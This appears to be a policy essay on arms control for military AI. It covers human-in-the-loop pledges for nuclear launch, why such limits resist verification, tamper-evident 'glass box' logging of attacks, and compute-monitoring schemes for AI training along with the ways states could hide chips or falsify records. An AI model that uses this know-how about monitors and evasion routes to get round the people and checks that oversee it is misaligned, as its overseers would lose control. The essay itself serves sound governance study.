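| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" | Not specified | Keep control and take "ultimate responsibility" |
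| American report, 2026 | Nuclear weapons | Informing and executing a decision | Be "in the loop" |
| Russian report, 2026 | Nuclear weapons | Not specified | Play "a decisive role" |
| China's account of Washington, September 2026 | All AI | Not specified | Keep "control" |
| Bessent's account of Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Major" military action, or any military decision by AI | The decision or the launch | Be "involved" |

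The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of force than the promises about nuclear weapons, but it may cover fewer of the steps that lead to using force. Suppose an AI system wrongly warns the president that missiles are on their way, no person checks the warning before it arrives, and the president orders a nuclear strike. The United States would have broken its 2022 promise, because no human controlled a critical step in informing the president. It would have kept to the Biden–Xi statement, and probably to the Shenzhen understanding, because a human made the decision and launched the operation.

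Human checks on warnings of an attack have mattered before. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported it as a malfunction. A promise to keep humans in control of only the decision to launch would let a government replace an officer like Petrov with software.

Small changes in wording can also alter what a government has to do. Suppose software performs five critical tasks between the first radar signal and the president's briefing. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review required a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing" the president, so a person would have to take part in all five. The 2026 report requires a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing the president, and one officer who presents the software's conclusions might satisfy that.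 This may be only a difference in drafting, since the Arms Control Association treats the 2026 report as reaffirming the same policy.

### Russia's objection to undefined terms

In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, Russia accepted human control as an important constraint on weapons that use AI, and said that the person who decides to use force bears responsibility. But it opposed putting several popular phrases into international agreements, including "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement", arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

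Russia has a point that "meaningful" human control is open to interpretation. One government might consider control meaningful if an officer has five seconds to approve each target, while another might require enough time to look at the evidence. Both could sign the same text and use their weapons quite differently. Something similar happened in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union limited "heavy" missiles without agreeing on what the word meant.

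However, Russia's own report for the 2026 conference has the same fault, since nobody has defined a "decisive role" for human judgement either. Russia's comment listed several ways to exercise human control, which gives each state considerable freedom to choose its own. If vagueness is the problem, negotiators could list the actions that need a person's approval, such as selecting a target or sending a launch order, and specify how much time and information that person must have.

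### What the promises leave out

In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or guidelines for the use of AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice. The United States and China can now hold such talks through their dialogue, but they have not announced any shared definitions.

None of the promises requires a state to declare which of its military systems use AI or what those systems may do without human approval. START I, by comparison, included a shared database of warhead numbers for each type of missile. The promises also give no one a right to inspect anything, and inspectors might struggle to learn much from software in any case.

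There is no procedure for a suspected breach either. Suppose American officers see Chinese drones attack a ship two seconds after sighting it, which seems too fast for a person to have approved the attack. The United States could not request a challenge inspection, as it can when it suspects a breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It could ask China what happened through the new incident channel, but nothing the two governments have announced would oblige China to answer.

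## Whether a limit on what a military AI may do can be checked

Suppose a country has two command systems with the same computers, sensors and AI model. Either can choose targets and write an attack order. System A holds each order until an officer approves it. System B has the same approval button but can send the order to the weapons without waiting. The only difference is a software setting. The promise by the United States and Russia to stop aiming missiles at each other also concerned a software setting. A promise to keep humans in the loop would allow System A and forbid System B.

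Satellite photographs would show two identical buildings, and an inspector inside would find identical machines, with officers at identical consoles. Examining the AI model wouldn't help, since both systems use the same one. Even if the models differed, people generally can't work out the rules an advanced model follows from the vast number of numerical values that make it up, as Lin (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. The inspector would have to read the ordinary program code that controls the approval step. Lin doubts that even this would be enough, because a determined adversary could fairly easily disguise what the code does.

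*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that earlier arms control relied on physical measurements that trained experts could check against objective standards, and that nothing comparable exists for AI. It adds that interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's inner workings in terms people can understand, is not yet mature enough to give conclusive evidence. In the example, even perfect interpretability would not tell the two systems apart, because the difference lies outside the model.

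The setting could also change quickly. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that making a weapon fully autonomous might require only a software switch. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that a state could upload new software soon after an inspection. If inspectors came twice a year and the change took five minutes, two clean inspections would show only that System A was waiting for its officers on those two days.

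To prove even that much, the country would have to show foreigners how its officers authorise attacks, what the software does when it loses contact with them, and perhaps how it ranks targets. An enemy could use this information to plan a surprise attack. This is a severe form of the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, because the access would reveal a great deal but provide very little reassurance.

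### How soon a breach would matter

A country usually has months or years to detect a breach involving missile silos and respond before it matters. A breach involving the two command systems takes five minutes, and the other side may see no sign of it until the weapons fire.

Suppose System A attacks a target two minutes after sighting it, because an officer has to look at the target first, while System B attacks after ten seconds. A rival might need an hour of fighting to notice that System B's attacks were coming too fast for an officer to have looked at each target, and five more minutes to change the setting in its own system. The rival can respond in time if System B's speed would take a day to decide the battle, but not if System B could destroy most of the rival's aircraft in the first 20 minutes. With nuclear weapons, the first sign might be the launch itself, about half an hour before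 the warheads arrive.

To respond quickly, the rival must also have built and tested its own autonomous mode. A government that wants to be able to respond to a breach therefore has a reason to keep the forbidden mode ready, which gives other governments a reason to distrust it.

A promise to keep to a limit would be easier to trust if switching to a prohibited system took longer. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024) makes the same point about converting civilian AI to military use. If turning System A into System B took six weeks of work that inspectors could recognise, a clean inspection would give some assurance for six weeks.

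If the setting could be changed in five minutes, a worst-case planner would treat both systems as autonomous, because either could be attacking without human approval by the time fighting began. Despite the promise, the planner would prepare for both to attack ten seconds after sighting a target. A planner who went by probability would instead ask how likely the other government was to change the setting, and in what circumstances. The answer depends on the government's intentions, which inspectors cannot learn by examining the computers.

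### The sceptical argument

These difficulties suggest a simple argument against promises such as the Shenzhen understanding:

1. An agreement matters only if the parties can verify it.
2. Nobody can verify a limit on what a military AI may do without a human decision.
3. Therefore, such an agreement does not matter.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Lin accepts the second premise almost completely, writing that an agreement to limit AI in nuclear command, or for any military purpose, would be "fundamentally unverifiable". But Lin does not accept the first, calling the existing statements on human control useful but insufficient. Lin thinks governments can reduce the risks from their own AI by restraining themselves, but advises them not to rely on a rival's restraint.

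### Reasons to keep a promise nobody can check

A government has its own reasons not to let software start a nuclear war. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist in nuclear arms control, argued on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that removing the human from the first decision to use nuclear weapons would add a lot of risk for very little benefit. It would save the president a few minutes, and the United States already has plans in case an attack kills the president. McGuire thinks Russia has an automated system, known as Dead Hand, because its leaders trust their officers less to carry out a launch order and fear that a first strike would destroy the chain of command.

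States also keep some promises that nobody verifies. Gubrud and Altmann's examples are the bans on bullets that expand in the body, on weapons whose fragments X-rays can't detect, and on blinding lasers. But armies lose little by giving up these weapons. Autonomy could be worth much more to them, as Gubrud and Altmann say of swarming weapons designed to attack tanks, ships or aircraft. The precedents therefore support a promise about nuclear launch, where automation offers little advantage, better than they support one about drones.

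Domestic law can also bind officials who would ignore a promise to a foreign government. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the National Security Council, reads Congress's policy on "positive human actions" in nuclear launches as covering more than the president's own order. In his reading, if the president delegated a decision to a commander in the field, that commander would have to take part too. According to LawAI, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 also requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard assessment for the models it uses. In 2023 members of Congress introduced a stricter bill that would have barred federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system.

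Some countries' laws reassure outsiders more than others'. A Chinese analyst can read an American statute and watch congressional hearings on whether the Pentagon is obeying it, but an American analyst would find it much harder to learn what orders the Chinese armed forces have received. Even in the United States, a statement of policy is weaker than a prohibition with penalties.

An agreement can matter even if governments would keep control anyway, because officials within a government disagree and change their minds, and a public promise can decide what engineers build and officers practise. McGuire recalls suggesting in mid-2021, while working at the White House, that the United States should promise not to use AI for decisions on nuclear use. Defence officials found the idea strange, and McGuire thinks the promise got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review partly because they had more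 pressing concerns. In 2026 a Pentagon spokesperson said that the policy had not changed and that nobody was considering changing it. McGuire helped to write the policy and may overrate it, but the story suggests that a sentence few officials cared about can become the starting point for later statements.

Promises probably influence design most while armed forces are still deciding how to use a technology. Perry World House argues that this period will last for years, because militaries adopt AI much more slowly than companies improve it. If a country spends ten years training officers to approve attacks and buying equipment that requires their approval, switching to autonomy will take more than a quick change to the software settings.

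### What evidence there could be

Saltini and Pan's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) says there is no simple way to verify promises of human control, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that states may have no way to verify them at all. This is true of the setting itself, but the second premise is too strong if "verify" means gathering enough evidence to change a sensible estimate. The table compares some possible sources of evidence about the two systems. The times are rough guesses.

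| Evidence | What it could show | Time needed to change it | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval setting | Whether the system waits for an officer that day | Minutes | How the country authorises attacks |
| Physical gap between the AI and the weapons | That an order can't get through without a person | Days or weeks | How orders reach the weapons |
| Number of trained officers | Whether enough people work there to review each attack | Months | How many attacks the country expects to make |
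| Exercises | How the forces practise | Months | Tactics |
| Sealed records of attacks | Whether an officer approved each one | Impossible to change unnoticed | Little until the state hands over the data |

The physical gap is probably the most useful of these for nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) recommends keeping early-warning systems separate from the systems that authorise nuclear use, so that a person has to carry results between them. In System A, the AI could display its recommendation in one room, and an officer could walk to another room and type the order into a machine with no connection to the first. Inspectors can trace cables, though they might miss a hidden radio link. The gap would also prevent some accidents even without foreign inspection. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, proposes technical talks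 on a different kind of barrier, automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Kimball also wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and to accept independent audits.

Staffing is easier to calculate. If a command post attacks 1,000 targets an hour and an officer needs two minutes to examine each one, the post needs at least 34 officers on duty, or about 100 for three shifts. If a country has trained only ten, they can't be examining most of the targets. Altmann applies similar reasoning to drone swarms. If a swarm splits into more independent groups than the available operators could plausibly control, some are probably autonomous.

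Testing can also reveal a programme. Gubrud and Altmann think that powerful autonomous weapons would need so much development and testing in autonomous mode that a state would find the work hard to hide. This is plausible for swarms of aircraft, which have to be tested in flight, but less convincing for command software like System B, which engineers could test mostly in simulations.

### Checking human control after an attack

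Gubrud and Altmann's main proposal gives up on inspecting the setting. They would instead check, after an attack, whether a person had ordered it. A treaty would require a human decision for every attack by a remotely operated weapon, with narrow exceptions for defences against incoming missiles or shells. An international organisation would then check the records as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
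2. Software turns this record into a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A device with a published design, which they call a "glass box", stores the hash and the time of the order. It also sends them to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately logs the moment of firing.
4. Inspectors periodically collect the hashes from both boxes, while the state keeps the full records.
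5. Months later, the organisation asks for the full records of certain attacks, chosen at random or because something looked suspicious. It recalculates the hashes to make sure that nobody has changed the records.

If a weapon fired without an order, its glass box would contain a firing time but no earlier order to match it. The scheme also eases the trade-off between evidence and secrecy, because the hashes reveal nothing useful and the full records are released only when they no longer matter to the fighting. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with that of the weapons, because armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks.

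Random checks would catch frequent cheating much more reliably than rare cheating. Suppose a country makes 10,000 attacks, lets the software make 200 of them by itself, and fakes the orders for those 200. If the organisation examines 100 attacks at random, it has about an 87% chance of picking at least one of the 200. If the software makes only ten attacks by itself, the chance falls to about 10%, even though those ten could decide a battle.

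A state could also use weapons it had never registered, or refuse to hand over the records. Altmann says ways of cheating still need systematic study, and that nobody knows whether states will agree to release the data. States might be more willing to start with a voluntary version, in which a trusted third party would hold the hashes and, when a state wanted to rebut an accusation, confirm that a recording was genuine.

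The scheme would not distinguish System A from System B if the officers at System B had approved every attack so far. It would show only that the country had not yet used its ability to attack without their approval. A treaty that relied on the scheme would therefore restrain what the country does but leave its capability intact, which would not satisfy a worst-case planner.

### Why nuclear command is harder

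Gubrud and Altmann thought that their scheme would be enough for weapons aimed at people and ordinary military targets, but that strategic weapons might need stronger measures. Records of thousands of drone attacks can reveal a pattern of cheating during the war, and other governments can respond. With nuclear weapons there may be only one attack to examine, and learning months later that no human had ordered it would be of little use.

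Inspectors would also have much more to examine. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), by a retired US Air Force general, reports that the Air Force alone owns over 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications. Many other networks and sensors feed information into them. Inspectors could confirm that an officer had to approve every launch order and still miss an AI program in an intelligence agency that had shaped the officer's picture of the crisis. Shanahan warns that the officer might not know about the program either.

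Finally, few secrets are as sensitive as how a leader would order a nuclear attack. Inspectors who learned which communication links carry the order, or how long a decision takes, would know how to stop the country from retaliating. Even Saddam Hussein, who had no nuclear weapons to protect, refused inspectors access to his palaces partly for a similar reason.

### Being present and using judgement

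A promise to involve a human could be formally kept without serving its purpose. Lin gives the example of a national leader who makes the final decision using only information that a chain of software has provided.

The value of a human check depends heavily on independent information. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day of a crisis is 1 in 1,000. A warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of the days without one. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is only about 9%, because days without an attack are much more common. If a second, fully independent system with the same error rates also gives a warning, the chance rises to about 91%. A leader who sees only one combined recommendation can't tell whether it is based on one warning or two independent ones.

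Sometimes the sources only seem independent. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer, which then showed a Soviet attack. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack real, because a realistic tape imitates everything the sensors would report. Someone had to look beyond the sensor data to recognise the mistake.

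Even an officer with other information may not use it, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, worry that over time operators may mistake the software's suggestions for their own judgement. Shanahan expects the bias to be worse in a crisis, when people have little time, unclear information and extreme stress. If software is right 995 times out of 1,000, an officer who approves everything will be right just as often, and may not notice for months that they have stopped checking.

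The evidence that officers would defer too readily to software in a nuclear crisis is mostly expert opinion. Lin, for example, supports the point with general articles from a consultancy and a business magazine. There have been few nuclear crises to learn from, and in the best-known false alarm, in 1983, Stanislav Petrov did not trust the warning system. Saltini and Pan point out that operators can also err by distrusting a system that is working properly. Automation bias is a good reason to test officers, but nobody knows how often they would defer to the software in a real emergency.

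A government could measure whether its officers judge an AI's recommendations or just approve them by planting false ones in exercises. Catching 18 out of 20 would clearly show that the officers were judging, while catching only two would show that they were mostly approving whatever they were given. Sealed records could also include the time each officer took. But a government would be reluctant to show a rival which false recommendations its officers had approved, because the rival would learn how to deceive them. The test is therefore much more useful for a government that wants to keep its own promise than for one that wants to check a rival's.

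Gubrud and Altmann would require a commander to have enough information to tell soldiers from civilians and to weigh the harm to civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. A commander without that information would have to hold fire. Few armed forces that use AI to find targets could meet this standard, because the software is meant to spare people from examining the raw data.

Saltini and Pan would rather limit the risk of accidents directly. They suggest that governments commit to keeping the chance of an accidental nuclear launch below, for instance, 1 in 10 million a year, whatever mixture of people and software they use. Engineers at nuclear power stations estimate such risks by multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails. As an invented example:

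| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| The AI reports an attack that is not happening | 1 in 10 each year |
| Other systems fail to correct the report | 1 in 1,000 |
| The duty officer fails to catch it | 1 in 100 |
| The leader orders a launch because of it | 1 in 10 |
| Accidental launch | 1 in 10 million each year |

If the duty officer approved everything, the risk would be 100 times higher, even with a human still in the loop. The method shows how much automation bias raises the risk, which a bare promise of human involvement does not. But it needs probabilities that nobody has measured for nuclear command, and Saltini and Pan accept that governments may be unable to estimate them with confidence. The limit would also be harder for a rival to check than the presence of a human in the loop, because it depends on every part of the system.

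### When governments would be most tempted to remove the human

A promise of human control is easiest to keep when officers can communicate with their weapons and have time to think. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* notes that autonomous weapons can keep operating where the signal to the operator fails. If an enemy jams the radio links, System A's drones have to wait or turn back, while System B's can keep attacking. The Arms Control Association recommends binding rules requiring autonomous weapons to shut down when they lose contact with their controllers. This would prevent some accidents, but it would also let an enemy disable the weapons by jamming them. An army that lost a battle this way would be strongly tempted to turn off the automatic shutdown before the next one.

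For nuclear forces, the equivalent danger is an attack that kills the leaders or cuts them off. A government can prepare for this without software by giving more people the authority to launch, although each one adds some risk of an unauthorised launch. McGuire expects that once a nuclear war had begun, leaders would delegate many decisions, some perhaps to AI. The promise is therefore much more likely to hold for the first decision to use nuclear weapons than for later ones.

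Short warning times can also leave too little time for a human check. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. If a careful human check takes one minute, it would use about 3% of the half hour a missile needs to fly between the United States and Russia, but in Pakistan's case the missile would land before the check was finished.

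AI could also relieve this pressure. If software processed sensor data in two minutes instead of the eight that people now take, the leader would have six more minutes to decide. Using AI to give warnings could therefore make it easier to keep humans in charge of launches, provided someone still checked the warnings. Lin notes that a government can also reduce the danger by getting rid of missiles it would have to launch quickly or lose, such as those in silos.

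The promise could also fail because one side wrongly believed that the other had already broken it. Shanahan thinks the mere perception of reduced human oversight could be destabilising. Suppose an army that keeps officers in control loses 10 units if its rival has automated its attacks and nothing if it hasn't, while an army that automates loses 2 units to accidents either way. The army does better to automate once it sees more than a 20% chance that its rival has done so. Because System A and System B look the same, a rumour could push that estimate above 20%, and the accused government could not quickly lower it.

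This fear should have less effect on decisions to launch nuclear weapons. An army whose officers take two minutes per target may lose a battle against a rival with automated drones, but a president whose submarines can survive any first strike has no need to automate nuclear launches because a rival has. Dead Hand did not lead the United States to want a copy. That could change if AI made submarines easier to find. Vaddi doesn't think this is close, but McGuire doubts that navies can count on hiding such large vessels for even the next five to ten years. A country that lost confidence in its submarines would have less time to decide whether a warning was real, and so a stronger reason to let software decide.

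## Limits on computing power and what they leave open

Inspectors can find little evidence of whether a promise about software settings is being kept, so many proposed AI agreements limit or monitor compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run a system. Training is the stage in which a model learns from data, and for the most advanced models it takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The chips need buildings, electricity and cooling, which outsiders can look for, much as governments once used satellites to look for missile silos.

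### What there is to count

Proposals usually express a compute limit as the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Recent advanced models have taken around 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. If an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of that size would take 10,000 of these chips about 290 days, or 100,000 of them about 29 days.

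*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a threshold. One would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁷, so the loosest bans allow runs a thousand times as large as the strictest does. Three of the four would also license or monitor smaller runs.

A different kind of limit would cap the compute that companies use to make AI more capable but let them use more for safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to sort the uses of compute into these two groups. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let companies relabel capabilities research as something else. A limit on total operations avoids this problem because nobody has to decide what the computing is for.

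The chips are unusually easy to trace. ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC makes almost all of the chips, and three firms supply the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, something nobody could do for fermenters.

### One scheme, step by step

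Daley describes a possible agreement in which the United States and China would declare every large training run in advance. Each could still train models as powerful as it liked, so the agreement would provide warning but would not cap anything. A cap would need much the same machinery. Combined with details from other proposals, the scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. **Count the chips.** Each country declares where its AI chips are. Inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Monitors also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.
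2. **Set aside small sites.** Monitors ignore data centres with too few chips to carry out a large run.
3. **Declare large runs.** A developer that plans a run above the threshold reports it before starting.
4. **Keep records.** Data centres log what their chips do, in a form that reveals any later changes. A joint secretariat compares these logs with the chip inventory and other evidence.
5. **Inspect on suspicion.** If the figures don't match, the secretariat asks for access. The two countries have agreed beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what follows from one.

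The fourth step, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls compute accounting, resembles the check on a chemical factory's purchases and sales. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If its verified records account for 6.9 million, the missing 300,000 would be enough for about 4 × 10²³ operations. At that rate, a secret run of 10²⁵ operations would take about two years, but one of 10²⁴ would take less than three months, so a lower limit requires more complete records.

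A country could also falsify the records. To catch this, monitors could repeat a sample of the declared work and see whether they get the same results. They would need a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak the models and data.

Some parts of the scheme could start soon, but others are still research projects. The table draws on Scher and Thiergart and on Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*:

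| Part of the scheme | State of development |
|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips, with cameras | Possible now, if the host country lets them in |
| Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and spying | Possible now, but of uncertain reliability |
| Chips that report their own location | Need better protection against tampering |
| Chips that record their own work | Some of the security features exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
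| Devices that monitor traffic between chips or their power use | Need further design, manufacture and testing |
| A data centre that both sides trust | Nobody has built one |

Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually have six largely independent ways to verify compliance, each sufficient by itself if fully developed. They expect that, for now, a determined state could get around the technical ones. Their claims cover only activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

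The inventory works only if it is complete. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below. A site that a government was trying to hide would be harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips may have no known owner, and they can't rule out a hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. A site at the upper end of that range could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a month.

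Monitors would also have to work quickly. A state that secretly builds 100 missile silos still has to build the next 100, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy in hours. Daley concludes that detecting a forbidden training run only after the model has been copied gives no useful warning. He wants checks during training, a rapid procedure for challenges, and penalties that start with closer inspection and can extend to losing access to the other country's market.

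### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Monitoring compute involves the familiar trade-off between reassurance and secrecy, because one data centre may serve a chatbot company, an intelligence agency and the armed forces. Daley argues that AI makes the trade-off worse, because software that is better at detecting forbidden training is also better at extracting secrets from the same records. A series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computers are. The other side can also keep the records and analyse them again in five years with better software.

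Software that improves monitoring could still stop a deal if it also extracts more secrets from inspections. In the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, limited inspections had a 60% chance of detecting cheating and revealed secrets worth 6 units, below the limit of 9. Suppose new software raises the chance of detection to 70% with the same access, but also extracts secrets worth 10 units. The inspected state would then refuse access, because the monitor would gain more by exploiting the secrets than by keeping the deal.

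Better software could also make the deal safer than before, if it reached the same 60% using half the records and those records revealed only 4 units' worth of secrets. Daley's argument therefore depends on whether the inspected state can hand over evidence of compliance without revealing other sensitive information.

Daley's first remedy is to design for this separation, which he calls filterability. The inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, what they kept and whom they told. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that this would work against a hostile state. A filter also cannot control what spies infer from other sources.

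A second remedy deals with opponents who treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that an agreement is worthless. Daley would have independent teams test the methods of cheating under conditions agreed in advance, with public funding sources and repeated trials. The teams could publish how likely each method was to succeed without explaining how to do it. An opponent who demanded more access would then have to respond to the results. This should help with honest doubts, but someone who opposes any agreement could reject the teams.

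Daley also wants the two countries to begin testing equipment together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists from many countries spent two decades doing this for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI changes too fast for such a long process, so he proposes short rounds of tests that might start unofficially. He expects these measures to slow the vicious circle without ending it. None of them would help if one country believed that a lead in AI would give it lasting dominance, because it would then have no reason to warn its rival.

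### Compute as a measure of capability

Even perfect monitoring would measure only how much computing went into a model. The model's capabilities also depend on its developers' methods, which keep improving.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, and then related capability *C* to training compute *F*:

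*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much a model gains from more compute, and *b* reflects the quality of the methods. Comparing models of different sizes trained with the same methods gave an estimate of 0.168 for *k*. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability a year later with about one-sixth of the compute, because e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

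At that rate, a result that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after. The next table shows how many H100s could do this in 290 days, at the speed assumed earlier, and what Koopmanschap and Barten's account suggests a satellite would see:

| | Operations needed | Chips needed | Visible from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 10,000 | Large cooling plant on a fairly small building |
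| In one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,700 | Cooling units much like those of a hospital or hotel |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 280 | A few shipping containers with ordinary air conditioning |

After about 15 months, a ban on training runs above 10²⁵ operations would no longer prevent developers from matching what takes 10²⁶ operations today. Negotiators could keep lowering the limit, but monitors would then have to find smaller and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as limits drop, the search for hidden chips will fail well before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of known data centres. A lower limit also covers more companies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ because it could burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

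The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate *k* for only three families of models, all made by Meta, and they put the yearly gain between 1 (no improvement) and 50. At 50, the ban would stop covering the result after seven months. The calculation also assumes that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many methods help large runs much more. In his invented example, a technique makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ only 1.1 times. If such methods account for most of the progress, someone with 280 chips will have to wait longer than two years.

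A compute limit could still slow AI down a good deal. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 points a year on their scale, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods alone would have added about 0.3 points a year. By that estimate, freezing compute would have cut the pace by a little under half. The slowdown might have been greater, since researchers also need compute to discover better methods.

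Recent models took less compute than many outsiders thought. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some of the most capable models available. Days earlier, Sacks had put leading models at roughly 10²⁷. Two of the four proposals with thresholds ban only runs above that level, so their bans would not have covered most of that year's Claude models.

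In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the first writer called this really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, and that Anthropic's strongest models may be among the exceptions. He guessed that one of them, Claude Fable 5, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Methods three times as efficient would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it. The reply is fair, but it suggests that a limit may be useful only if it is close to the dangerous level, which nobody has established.

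### Gains that come after the main training run

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results. A limit that covers only pretraining, the stage Scher and Thiergart concentrate on, can miss most of what makes a model useful.

Kaplan wrote the article in reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that laboratories pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost identical losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored only 137. A cap on loss would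 therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that capping pretraining could push laboratories towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe.

A limit on all training compute would close that gap, but a model can also get better results by using more computing after training. Suppose a model solves a type of programming problem in 5% of attempts. If it makes 100 independent attempts and a test picks out any that work, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. A training limit would not cover the computing used for those extra attempts. This method works best where a computer can check the answer, as with code or mathematical proofs. It would help much less in judging whether a missile warning is real.

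Some monitoring schemes deliberately restrict training AI models but not running them. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips in clusters of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each cluster and very slow ones to the outside. The clusters could answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. Countries might accept such a rule because their AI businesses could keep operating. They recognise that later agreements may have to cover running models too. Daley describes compute as "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself".

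Kaplan proposes testing capability directly, with a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the laboratories. Rival governments would find this much harder to accept than a count of chips, because they would have to let foreigners test their best models, and the testers would need proof that they had the same model the country was using. Compute is a cruder measure, but a rival can learn something about it without access to the model.

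### Strength and authority

All these measures concern how strong an AI system may become. None of them restricts what its owner may let it do. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and another rule requires a human to approve every missile launch:

| System | Ban on runs above 10²⁵ | Human approval of launches |
|---|---|---|
| Small model that can launch missiles by itself | Complies | Violates |
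| Small model that advises an officer | Complies | Complies |
| Large model that only writes reports | Violates | Complies |
| Large model that can launch missiles by itself | Violates | Violates |

The promises about nuclear weapons are meant to prevent the first system, a model that reads radar signals and decides whether to fire. Such a model could be very small. If its training took 10²¹ operations, one H100 could do the work in a month, and the run would fall below every threshold in the four proposals. The system is dangerous because it is connected to the missiles. Launch authority doesn't even require modern AI, as Russia's Dead Hand shows.

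A compute limit might make the danger slightly worse if an army is going to let software fire weapons anyway, because a weaker model may mistake more airliners for missiles. But if the army had a stronger and more reliable model, it could also decide to give software authority that it would otherwise have kept for officers. Nobody has evidence about which effect would be larger.

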